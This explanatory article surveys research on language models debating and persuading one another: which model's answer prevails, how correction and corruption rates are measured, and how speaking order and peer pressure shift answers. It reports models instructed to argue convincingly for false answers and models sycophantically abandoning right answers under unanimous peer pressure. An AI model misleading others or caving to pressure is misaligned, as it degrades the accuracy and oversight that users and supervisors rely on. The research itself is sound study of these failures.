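# Which model wins the argument: persuasion between stronger and weaker language models

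## How language models argue toward one answer

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and writes text of its own. Since 2023, researchers have often put one question to several such models, let each read what the others wrote, and taken a single answer from the group. Some models change their answers after reading the others, and these changes determine the group's answer. When one model is better than the rest, the group may end with that model's answer or with a worse model's. Most published experiments use models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and a finding about a small model from 2024 is established for current systems only if someone has repeated the test on them.

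*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) includes one such exchange. The models were told that talent and effort each affect admission to elite institutions, and that talent and hard work have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. They were then asked whether talent affects how hard a student works. The right answer is "no". Alibaba's Qwen3 answered "no" because nothing in the description leads from talent to effort, while DeepSeek-R1 answered "yes" because the correlation is large. Qwen3 replied that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students. Applicants with modest talent usually got in by working hard, and very talented ones could get in without doing so, so the two traits are negatively correlated in this group even though neither causes the other. DeepSeek-R1, the weaker model overall, then changed its answer to "no". On the full test of 10,112 yes-or-no questions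 about cause and effect, Qwen3 alone was right 84.16% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 78.03%.

When exactly one of two models is right on a yes-or-no question, the argument can end in four ways. The wrong model may adopt the right answer, as DeepSeek-R1 did, which is a correction. The right model may adopt the wrong answer, which is a corruption. Both may keep their answers. Or, if they revise at the same time, they may swap answers and still disagree. Agreement alone doesn't show whether a correction or a corruption occurred, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from questions whose answers the researchers already know.

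### Consensus debate, judged debate and one-way persuasion

Consensus debate is the most common of the three arrangements that supply the evidence. Most later studies follow the form used in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each model first answers alone and writes out its reasoning. A program then adds the other models' answers to each model's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and the majority answer at the end becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues used three copies of the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two rounds. The group answered 81.8% of short arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0% for one copy alone and 69.0% for a vote without discussion. They described the models as "agreeable" and found that instructions that made them more stubborn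 led to longer debates and better final answers. Some debates still ended with every copy confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

Discussion can also produce an answer that no model gave at the start. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, an early Google model, on a question about a 200-gigabyte download that restarts partway through. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. After reading Bard's reasoning, ChatGPT reached the correct answer of 160. Such cases fall outside the four endings and are the best reason to think that debate can do more than choose among the models' initial answers.

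The rules differ between studies and can favour one side. In Vamosi's version, two models argue until they agree, without a vote. If they still disagree after four turns, the second speaker's last answer stands. This rule favours the second speaker whether or not it is right, though Vamosi chose the first speaker at random, which spreads the advantage over both models. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Their models argued about one character at a time and voted on each, and a further model broke ties. In all these versions, nobody assigns the models positions. Each model argues for the answer it reached itself and may drop that answer at any point.

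In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides and a third party picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both debaters see the question, state an answer and take turns making statements, and then a human judge who has read the whole exchange decides who won. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a debate changes the judge's mind. Each debate concerns a pair of statements, one true and one false, on a technical subject that few people know well. One pair concerns whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s constrained an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. The judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.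 Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defend one statement each, for three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge picks again. The difference between the two picks is the effect of the debate. For comparison, the study also includes a "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one assigned statement, true or false, while the judge asks it questions.

The simplest arrangement is the one-way persuasion test, in which one model, the persuader, writes an argument, and another, the receiver, answers the question before and after reading it. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, keeping only the questions that the receiver had got right alone. They told the persuader to assume that a particular wrong option was true and to explain why it made sense. One question was which animals had supplied the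 influenza viruses behind most pandemics, and the persuader had to defend "humans". It argued that a virus must adapt to people before it can cause a pandemic, and that sustained spread among people defines a pandemic. Both points are reasonable, but neither bears on where the viruses come from. The receiver's written reasoning shifted from the origin of the viruses to their spread, and it changed its answer to "humans".

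Every receiver in that test starts out with the right answer, so the factual half can only measure how easily an argument misleads a model, not whether it can correct one. A receiver that ignored all advice would score very well. The layout is also flawed because the right answer was always option A and the false target was always option D. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the two, the pattern across models held but the rates changed, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

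A result from one arrangement can't be assumed to apply to another. A persuader in a one-way test, or a debater in a judged debate, may be defending a claim that it would reject if asked directly. In consensus debate, a stronger model usually argues for the right answer because it usually has one, so when it wins, it is hard to tell whether its arguments were better or its answer was just correct. Assigning sides removes this difficulty but makes the situation less natural.

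### Stronger and weaker

The stronger model here is the one with the higher accuracy when each model answers the same questions alone, and the capability gap is the difference between the two accuracies in percentage points. In Vamosi's pair, the gap was about 6 points in favour of Qwen3. The definition is deliberately limited to accuracy on one set of questions and leaves out eloquence, speed and reputation.

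Size is a tempting substitute. Developers state it in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and within one series of models more parameters usually bring better results. Across series the rule breaks down. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, gave 262 hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to models from several developers:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy alone |
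|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 12 billion | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 66.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 7 billion | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 44.2% |

Gemma has about a sixth of Llama's parameters but scores more than 23 points higher. Nilayam and colleagues counted missing or unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model follows the required format. This hardly matters in a debate, because a model that cannot give a readable answer does not help the group.

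Price is no better a guide, because it reflects the cost of running a model and the seller's commercial choices more than performance on a given task. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) compared models that run on a single desktop machine, where the main resource a model uses is memory. The best model for one task used 81 gigabytes, while the best for looking up references used 9.6. The test was small, and its task of checking figures relied on only five planted or known defects. It shows that the model using the least memory can be the best at a task, but not how often this happens.

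General rankings are similarly misleading because they average over tasks on which the order of models differs. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models separately on clinical, coding, legal and mathematical questions. GPT-4o-mini came first on the clinical and coding questions but fifth in mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranged from fifth to first. A Gemini Flash model won the pooled ranking but led in only one of the four subjects. The average Kendall's tau between the four rankings was 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A panel of other models produced these rankings without an answer key, so they reflect judged quality rather than accuracy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also found that a model's rank on a test of common sense typically differed by six or seven positions from its rank on practical tasks. That comparison included models as old as Pythia, from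 2023.

Even when one model beats another on every task, the size of its lead may vary. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B alone on three benchmarks. Llama led on all of them, by 15.4 points on common-sense questions and by 42.2 on grade-school arithmetic problems. A team of these two is therefore mildly unbalanced on the common-sense questions and severely unbalanced on the arithmetic.

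Some researchers measure a model's strength by more than accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose their debaters and judges from public leaderboards because they consider capability to include other skills, such as persuasion, though they acknowledged the method's limits. This broader measure suits their question, which is whether a less capable judge can supervise more capable debaters. It is poorly suited to studying who persuades whom, because if strength already includes persuasiveness, the claim that stronger models persuade better is partly true by definition. Measuring accuracy separately makes it possible to test that claim.

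### Families and mixed teams

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name, data and training methods, such as Qwen, Gemma or Llama. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) uses a same-family panel of GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol and a mixed panel of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The panels discuss matters of opinion, so the results can show whether the models change their positions but not whether they move toward the truth.

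Models with different names can be related, as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 that argued about talent and effort are. That DeepSeek-R1 was a smaller version, which its developers made by training a Qwen2.5 model further on the output of the full DeepSeek-R1. Vamosi expected the two to differ enough, because Qwen3 had twice the training text and a revised design, but did not measure how much their errors overlapped.

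People combine a strong model with cheaper ones partly to save money. The strong model may be expensive, or its provider may limit the number of requests, and they hope to spread its ability across the team. But debate uses many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). In the setup of Nilayam and colleagues, three models speak in five rounds, which makes 15 calls, and each call after the opening round includes the full text of the others' answers. Across nine pairings in which the added model was the stronger one, the debate used between 41 and 87 times as many tokens as one call to that model. The team beat that single call in only three of the nine pairings, even when its best round was picked with hindsight. Token counts don't translate directly into dollars, because a small model's tokens cost less. Still, a team saves money only where the stronger model is not freely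 available.

The other reason is the hope that different models make different mistakes. For illustration, suppose three models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a majority of them is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% if they are copies that always fail together. But if one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, also with unrelated errors, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, well below the best model alone. The weaker models can outvote the stronger one when it is right, so a mixed team can match its best member only if that member persuades others in those cases.

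Nilayam and colleagues teamed one copy of Gemini-2.5-Flash with two of GPT-4.1 on the hard mathematics problems. Before any discussion, the two models were right 79.7% and 77.1% of the time, but at least one team member was right on 87.2% of the problems. After four rounds of discussion, the vote was right on 82.3%, so the team still missed some problems that at least one member had initially solved.

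Early results suggested that two different models could solve more problems by debating than either could alone. On 20 arithmetic problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two solved 17 by debating, though 20 problems are too few to be conclusive. In some later tests, debate between different models clearly failed to help. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models as graders, the best debating team of three different Qwen models scored 84.52%, while its strongest member scored 87.81% alone. Because all three models came from one family, the result is stronger evidence against mixing models of unequal strength than against mixing families.

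### Two expectations about who prevails

One view is that the better reasoner should win, because a sound argument is easier to defend than an unsound one and a model that reads it can check the steps. Debate should therefore correct errors more often than it introduces them, as happened in the exchange about admitted students. The logic puzzles of Wu and colleagues also support this view. Teams with stronger members finished higher, and changing the speaking order or the number of rounds did little for teams of weak models. This result supports the view less than it seems to, since a plain vote among stronger models would also produce better answers without any persuasion.

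The rival view is that the more fluent and insistent model wins, whether or not it is right. A receiver that needs an argument often can't reliably judge it, so it may rely on signs that are easier to read, such as length, confidence and repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that a model persuaded one small receiver more often by just repeating its conclusion than by giving its actual reasoning. Wu and colleagues, whose data partly support the first view, also saw weaker teams converge early on persuasive but unsound arguments.

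On most questions the two views predict the same outcome, because the stronger model is usually right and often more fluent as well. Their predictions differ when the weaker model has the right answer. If arguments win on their merits, the stronger model should then change its answer about as readily as the weaker one does when the stronger one is right. If fluency or insistence decides, the stronger model should keep its wrong answer and often persuade the weaker one to adopt it. Vamosi's totals show that the stronger model does sometimes move toward the weaker one's answer. After debate, Qwen3, the stronger of the two, rose from 84.16% to 89.41%, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 78.03% to 87.45%. Each gain is the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions, so the same gain can come from a few changes in one direction or from many in both.

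## Influence and accuracy: how to tell which model won and whether it should have

Researchers use three measures to understand gains in accuracy like those in Vamosi's experiment. Influence measures which model won, while the correction rate and the corruption rate show whether the changes in answers were for the better.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, define influence for teams that contain a stronger and a weaker model. They first ask each model to answer every question alone. They then keep only the questions on which the two models gave different answers and the team later settled on one of those two. Influence is a share of the questions kept:

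influence of the stronger model = (questions on which the team ends with the stronger model's answer) ÷ (all questions kept)

The weaker model's influence is 100% minus the stronger model's. This measure excludes questions on which the models agreed from the start, because their outcome does not show which model influenced the other. It also excludes questions that ended in a third answer, because neither model prevailed. The 200-gigabyte download is one such case, where discussion produced an answer that neither model had held. About 45% of the questions in these experiments remained.

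Nothing in this formula refers to the right answer. When a question has ten options, two models can be wrong in different ways, and the one whose wrong answer survives still gains influence. The other two measures need an answer key. They follow one model, or a team's majority answer, from before the discussion to after it:

correction rate = (wrong answers that became right) ÷ (all answers that were wrong at the start)

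corruption rate = (right answers that became wrong) ÷ (all answers that were right at the start)

Because the two rates have different denominators, comparing them directly can mislead. If a model starts with accuracy A, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × correction rate − A × corruption rate

A model that starts at 80% has four right answers for every wrong one, so discussion helps it only if its correction rate is more than four times its corruption rate. A model that starts at 60% needs a ratio above only 1.5. The same debate can therefore make one model more accurate and the other less accurate, even if both are equally open to argument.

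*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports a debate among three copies of GLM-4.6 on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Before the debate, the majority was right on 152 questions. The debate corrupted 6 of those answers and corrected 5 of the other 48. The correction rate, 10.4%, was more than twice the corruption rate, 3.9%, yet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. That one-question difference means nothing by itself, and the accuracy figures don't show that the debate reversed eleven answers.

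### An illustration with 100 questions

In a made-up example, a stronger and a weaker model answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The stronger model is right on 80 and the weaker on 60, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 48 questions (0.8 × 0.6), only the stronger on 32, only the weaker on 12, and neither on 8. When both are wrong, they give the same answer because there are only two options, so they disagree on 44 questions. After discussion, the team adopts the stronger model's answer on 26 of the 32 questions where only the stronger model is right, and on 7 of the 12 where only the weaker model is right.

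| Right before discussion | Questions | Team takes stronger model's answer | Team takes weaker model's answer | Team is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | no disagreement | no disagreement | 48 |
| Only the stronger | 32 | 26 | 6 | 26 |
| Only the weaker | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 8 | no disagreement | no disagreement | 0 |
| All questions | 100 | 33 | 11 | 79 |

The stronger model wins 33 of 44 disagreements, so its influence is 75%. The team scores 79, but it would have scored 80 by always following the stronger model and 92 by always picking whichever model was right.

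An influence of 75% looks about right here, since a team that chose correctly every time would side with the stronger model in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or 73%. But the team took the stronger model's answer 81% of the time when that answer was right and 58% of the time when it was wrong. As a result, it gained 5 right answers by siding with the weaker model and lost 6. The same influence of 75% is compatible with any score from 69 to 91. The team would score 91 if it followed the stronger model in all 32 cases where that model was right and in one where it was wrong, and 69 if it followed the stronger model in all 12 cases where that model was wrong and in only 21 where it was right.

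How successful a debate looks also depends on which model's answers are tracked. Suppose both models adopt the team's answer. The weaker model then corrects 26 of its 40 errors (65%) and loses 7 of its 60 right answers (12%), so its score rises from 60 to 79. The stronger model corrects 5 of its 20 errors (25%) and loses 6 of its 80 right answers (7.5%), so its score falls from 80 to 79. If a study tracked only the weaker model, this debate would look like a great success. The weaker model's correction rate also understates how well it took advice, because the stronger model was also wrong on 8 of those 40 questions. Reception, which excludes those 8, is 26 of 32, or 81%.

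Assuming that the two models' errors are independent is generous. If the weaker model were right on only 4 of the questions that the stronger one missed, and both accuracies stayed the same, a perfect chooser would score 84 instead of 92, and the team would have much less to gain from listening to the weaker model.

### Why counting changed answers misleads

The share of answers that change during a debate is the easiest thing to measure because it needs no answer key, but it is a poor guide to the debate's effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues ran debates among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, separately, among copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The two models revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 0.705 for Sonnet and 0.726 for Llama. But debate turned a correct majority into a wrong one in 2.15% of cases for Sonnet and 8.46% for Llama.

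Counting only the harmful changes makes debate look worse than it is. Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro if every team had kept its initial majority answer. That rule would have prevented 251 corruptions (right answers changed to wrong ones) but also 804 corrections. In a separate set of debates with many more corruptions, simple rules that froze the answer based on signals from the first round came out slightly ahead, by 17 and 18 debates. Whether stopping a debate early helps depends on the balance of corruptions and corrections, which differs between models.

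Models also change their answers when no one argues with them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) measured how often, using five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently and disagreed on 1,040. Each copy then answered those 1,040 again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. It reconsidered the question alone, saw only its peers' answers, or saw their answers with their full reasoning. The copies changed their answers 37.0% of the time alone, 46.9% after seeing only the answers, and 50.6% after seeing the reasoning as well. The rates were similar on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (39.2%, 46.5% and 51.1%). Attributing every change made after reading peers' reasoning to the peers would therefore greatly overstate their influence.

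Hao and colleagues therefore use a strict definition of conformity. A copy conforms if it keeps its answer when it reconsiders alone but switches to a peer's answer when it sees what the peers chose. Five copies each answered 1,040 questions, giving 5,200 cases. In 3,277 of them the copy kept its answer when alone, and in 960 of those (29.3%) it conformed. Copies changed their answers 2,436 times after seeing their peers' answers, and the 960 cases of conformity make up 39.4% of these changes. More than half of the changes came from copies that had also changed their answer when alone, though not always to the same one.

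In the 960 changes, the copies corrected an error 349 times, gave up a right answer 295 times, and swapped one wrong answer for another 316 times. Whether to count that last group as harmful is a matter of convention, but it greatly affects the result. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) separates the revision rate, which is how often a model changes its answer, from the harmful share of those changes, and counts any change that ends in a wrong answer as harmful. By that rule, 64% of the 960 changes were harmful. If only the loss of a right answer counts, the figure is 31%.

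The rates also depend on whether any peer had the right answer. Among the 3,277 stable cases, 1,811 started wrong, and in 891 of those no peer had the right answer. The correction rate over all 1,811 was 19.3%, close to the 20.1% corruption rate among the 1,466 that started right. In the 920 wrong cases with at least one right peer, the correction rate was 37.9%. Some of the gap between 37.9% and 20.1% arises because copies with wrong answers had fewer peers on their own side and so faced more pressure to change. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for this, a wrong GPT-4o copy adopted a right peer's answer 33.1% of the time and a right copy adopted a wrong peer's answer 24.4% of the time, a difference of about 9 points in favour of right answers.

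Reading one another's reasoning did not make the copies' majority vote more accurate. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after the copies reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. In 487 cases, a copy held out against its peers' bare answers but gave way once it read their reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

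The strict definition relies on a single private reconsideration, but a copy that repeats its answer once may still change it on another try. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o each GPQA question three times in identical words, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. An instruction to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7%. GPT-4o is not typical of all models. On MMLU-Pro questions where their own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtracting the private rate from the debate rate would give a negative estimate of its peers' influence. Each percentage applies to one model and one set of prompts, but all three models need a private comparison.

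### Agreement in words and agreement in answers

Reading the transcript does not settle which model won either, because what models write about agreement can differ from the answers they give. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (September 2026) compares the two with five measurements: the level of agreement a model reports for its own reply, the level an outside model finds in the reply's text, changes in the model's chosen option from turn to turn, changes in the probability it gives to that option, and the difference between its first and last choice. Committees of two or three models debated 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. A program gave each turn a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction.

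The instructions strongly affected what the models wrote. Depending on the committee, models reported strong agreement with the other side in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. The outside model's reading matched these self-reports in 81.8% to 92.2% of replies, so the labels reflected the text. But the models rarely changed their answers. In two-member debates, they switched to another option in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the first ones. Mixing models from different developers made open disagreement more common but did not change the rate of switching.

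In an additional test, one model received a private instruction to oppose its partner's conclusion. The share of partners that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but partners changed their option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. The arguments did weaken at least one model's support for its own reasons. When Qwen3.8-27B and its partner were both disagreeing, Qwen's rating of its own earlier written position fell from 6.74 to 5.81 on a seven-point scale, while the probability of its chosen option stayed close to 91%.

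When a model reported strong agreement with a partner that had just disagreed with it, it changed its answer every time in committees of models from one family and 55% of the time in mixed committees. Each figure is based on only 16 to 20 turns.

The low rate of switching includes debates in which both models started with the same answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model yields to a partner who disagrees. In one debate about university education, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both started out completely disagreeing with the statement, so neither had a different answer to switch to. These models are far newer than GPT-4o, but the gap between their 5% and GPT-4o's 47% or 51% may also reflect different kinds of question and different starting points.

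### Controls for a test of who persuades whom

Measuring influence requires knowing what each model answers before it reads any other model's answer. When models speak in turn, only the first message is written without seeing another answer, so Xu and colleagues collected each model's standalone answer separately and measured influence against it.

Even a private answer may be a guess. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to answer questions alone, then told each one that its peers had all chosen a different answer. They estimate that lucky guesses make up about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. To filter out these guesses, they kept only the right answers that a model did not change when a single peer contradicted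 it. When four peers disagreed, models abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU, compared with 73.4% of the other right answers. The filter favors answers a model holds stubbornly as well as answers it knows, so 14.7% may underestimate how often pressure makes a model abandon an answer it knows. Without a filter, though, a study counts abandoned lucky guesses as successes for the persuader.

The same-model control deals with another source of confusion. In a mixed team, a model answers several times and also reads a different model, and either could change its answers. Nilayam and colleagues compare a team of two receivers and one different peer with a team of three copies of the receiver, on the same problems and under the same rules:

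effect of the different peer = (receivers' change in accuracy in the mixed team) − (change in accuracy in the same-model team)

On the hard mathematics problems, a team of three copies of Qwen-2.5-7B corrected 2.9% of wrong answers and corrupted 2.1% of right ones in the first exchange. When Gemma-3-12B replaced the third copy, the two remaining Qwen copies corrected 25.3% and corrupted 4.7%. Gemma's presence accounts for nearly all the corrections and more than half the corruptions.

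*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares three copies of a model debating with three copies reconsidering alone for the same number of rounds. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the questions had a fixed set of options. After three rounds of debate, the majority vote was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than before any discussion, though the smallest gain was too small to distinguish from zero. However, all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone.

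Unanimity after a debate is thus weak evidence that the answer is right. Batra and colleagues put a number on this with the correlation ρ between the copies' successes and failures:

effective independent voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

The three copies count as three voters if they err independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions that had first divided the copies, there were between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. To find out which copy had the better case, a researcher has to look at the answers from before the debate.

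In an ordinary debate, a model defends right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. In the illustration, the stronger model won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 58% when it was wrong. That difference could come from better arguments or from easier questions. To find out, researchers can assign the same persuader both the right and the wrong side of the same question, which Zhao and colleagues did not do in their factual test.

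Hussain and Nielbo show that a test in which peers are always wrong can miss the harm a method does. They gave each model the same script twice, with the peers asserting a wrong answer once and the right answer once. Reflection, a prompting method designed to stop models from following wrong peers, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points. But it also lowered, by 15.3 points, the share of errors that models corrected when their peers were right.

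The number of peers on each side has to stay fixed too. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that a GPT-4o copy had answered wrongly and varied how many of its four peers gave the right answer. The copy's final answer was right 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single model that faces two copies of another therefore starts at a disadvantage.

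### Speaking order and the capability gap

Xu and colleagues built their teams in just that way, with one copy of a stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of the last-round answers decided. Ten pairings drew on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and the questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks, about 200 from each. On average the weaker models were right 41.3% of the time alone and the stronger ones 62.3%. Each pairing ran twice, once with the stronger model speaking last and once with it speaking first:

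| | Stronger model speaks last | Stronger model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Team accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Speaking first gave the stronger model about 21 more points of influence when the models, questions and rules stayed the same. Even when it spoke last, it won most disagreements, although two weaker copies that shared an answer would outvote it. So it regularly persuaded at least one weaker copy to adopt its answer.

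The accuracy gain was much smaller than the gain in influence. Since about 45% of questions entered the influence measure, 21 points of influence correspond to roughly 9 more questions in every 100 that ended with the stronger model's answer, while accuracy rose by only 2.3 questions in 100. Most of these changes did not raise accuracy, because the stronger model's answer replaced one wrong answer with another or a gain on one question cancelled a loss on another. Xu and colleagues used personality prompts to shift influence and found that more influence for the better model can even go with less accuracy. The teams beat the stronger model alone in both orders, but they had twelve messages while it had a single answer. Without a same-model control, some of that advantage may come from the extra attempts.

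Speaking first increased the stronger model's influence less when the capability gap was larger. The gap averaged 21 points across pairings and benchmarks. When the stronger model spoke last, each extra point of gap was associated with 0.90 more points of influence. When it spoke first, the increase was only about 0.5 points, because it already won most disagreements. The advantage of speaking first therefore shrinks by about 0.39 points per point of gap, from an estimated 25 points of influence for a model 11 points ahead of its teammates to about 17 for one 31 points ahead. Team accuracy rose by 0.37 points per point of gap when the stronger model spoke last, but the loss in accuracy from speaking last did not change detectably with the gap.

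This may not be a general effect of capability, because only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, served as the stronger model. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap was at least 27 points in every pairing with Gemini 3 Flash and at most 17 in every pairing with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A larger gap therefore mostly means that Gemini 3 Flash was on the team, and something about that model other than its accuracy, such as how readily it yields, could produce part of the slope.

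The first position does not always carry the most weight. In the format of Du and colleagues, the models read one another's answers at the same time, so order only affects where each answer appears in the text. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later answers weigh more in this format. They used the answer key to place the copies with the right answer last, which no real team could do, and report gains of 22.8% for the small Qwen2.5-3B on two reasoning tests and of 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Hao and colleagues found almost no effect when they shuffled the order of the peers' answers for GPT-4o on GPQA, where the strict conformity rate went from 29.2% to 27.2%. These results likely differ from Xu's because in a debate by turns the other models read the opening message before they have answered, while in Du's format every model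 already has an answer. Researchers therefore need to vary the order within each format they use. In Xu's teams, the measured influence would have been 80% if the stronger model always opened and 59% if it always closed.

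## Persuadability: when a model gives up its answer and when it digs in

Speaking order changed influence by 21 points in Xu's teams, but whether a message changes an answer also depends on the model that receives it. Persuadability is how readily a receiver gives up its answer under argument or social pressure, whether or not it should. The rate of changed answers doesn't always distinguish between three habits. A stubborn model rarely changes its answer and a compliant model often does, in both cases regardless of whether its peer is right. A discriminating model changes its answer when its peer is right and keeps it when the peer is wrong.

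To tell these habits apart, researchers have to measure correction and corruption on the same model. Stubbornness makes both rates low and compliance makes both high, while a discriminating model has a high correction rate and a low corruption rate. As an illustration with made-up rates, suppose a receiver and a peer disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, so that exactly one of them is right each time:

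| Receiver | Changes its answer when the peer is right | Changes its answer when the peer is wrong | Right at the end, if the peer was right on 50 | Right at the end, if the peer was right on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 50 | 26 |
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 50 | 74 |
| Discriminating | 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 |

When a peer is right half the time, a model that always keeps its answer scores the same as one that always defers. Always deferring scores nearly as well as judging when to defer if the peer is much stronger, so a test in which the peer is usually right may not distinguish the two.

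Researchers disagree about which changes of answer count as good. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) sorts changes by the message that prompted them. A pressure message only asserts disagreement, as in "are you sure?", while an evidence message supplies new information about the question. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls a model stubborn if it keeps its original answer when a document in its prompt contradicts it, even though the documents in that test are deliberately false. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support the model had for it at the time, because the model cannot see the answer key. Debate studies usually judge a change by whether the new answer is correct. This is the right way to measure how discussion affects accuracy, but it can count a sensible change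 as a failure, for example when good evidence happens to point to the wrong answer.

### Six peers that agree

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) measured both rates on four small open-weight models. They used 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering logic, object tracking, school science, common misconceptions and professional knowledge. Each model first answered alone, then read one-line messages from six invented peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. In one condition all six peers gave the right answer, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

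Six wrong peers raised the corruption rate from 15.6% to 62.9%. Six right peers raised the correction rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. The averages cover very different models:

| Model | Corruption, six wrong peers | Correction, six right peers | Answers changed when all six peers were unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 44.3% |
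| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | 25.3% |

Qwen followed almost any unanimous group and Gemma followed almost none, whether the group was right or wrong. Gemma therefore rarely gave up a right answer, but it also kept 95% of its errors when all six peers had the right answer, which a study that counts only corruption would miss. Llama and Mistral abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. They also changed about 44% of their answers when the peers said only that they were unsure, so part of their apparent compliance is instability, like the changes that Hao and colleagues saw when GPT-4o reconsidered alone.

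The paper's title rests on a comparison of increases, 47.3 points for corruption and 18.8 for correction, but the choice of baseline enlarges the difference. In the mixed condition used as the baseline, the right answer already had three votes and no wrong answer had more than one, which pulled wrong models toward the right answer and helped right models keep it. Qwen corrected 55.6% of its errors in that condition, so six right peers could add at most 44 points, while its corruption rate started at 4.1% and could rise much further. When all six peers agree, the corruption rate for the four models together is 11 points higher than the correction rate, compared with the 28-point difference between the increases. For Qwen, the correction rate is slightly higher. The asymmetry holds in the other three models and in every dataset, ranging from 56.2% corruption against 48.4% correction on questions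 about geometric shapes to 71.0% against 45.2% on logical deduction.

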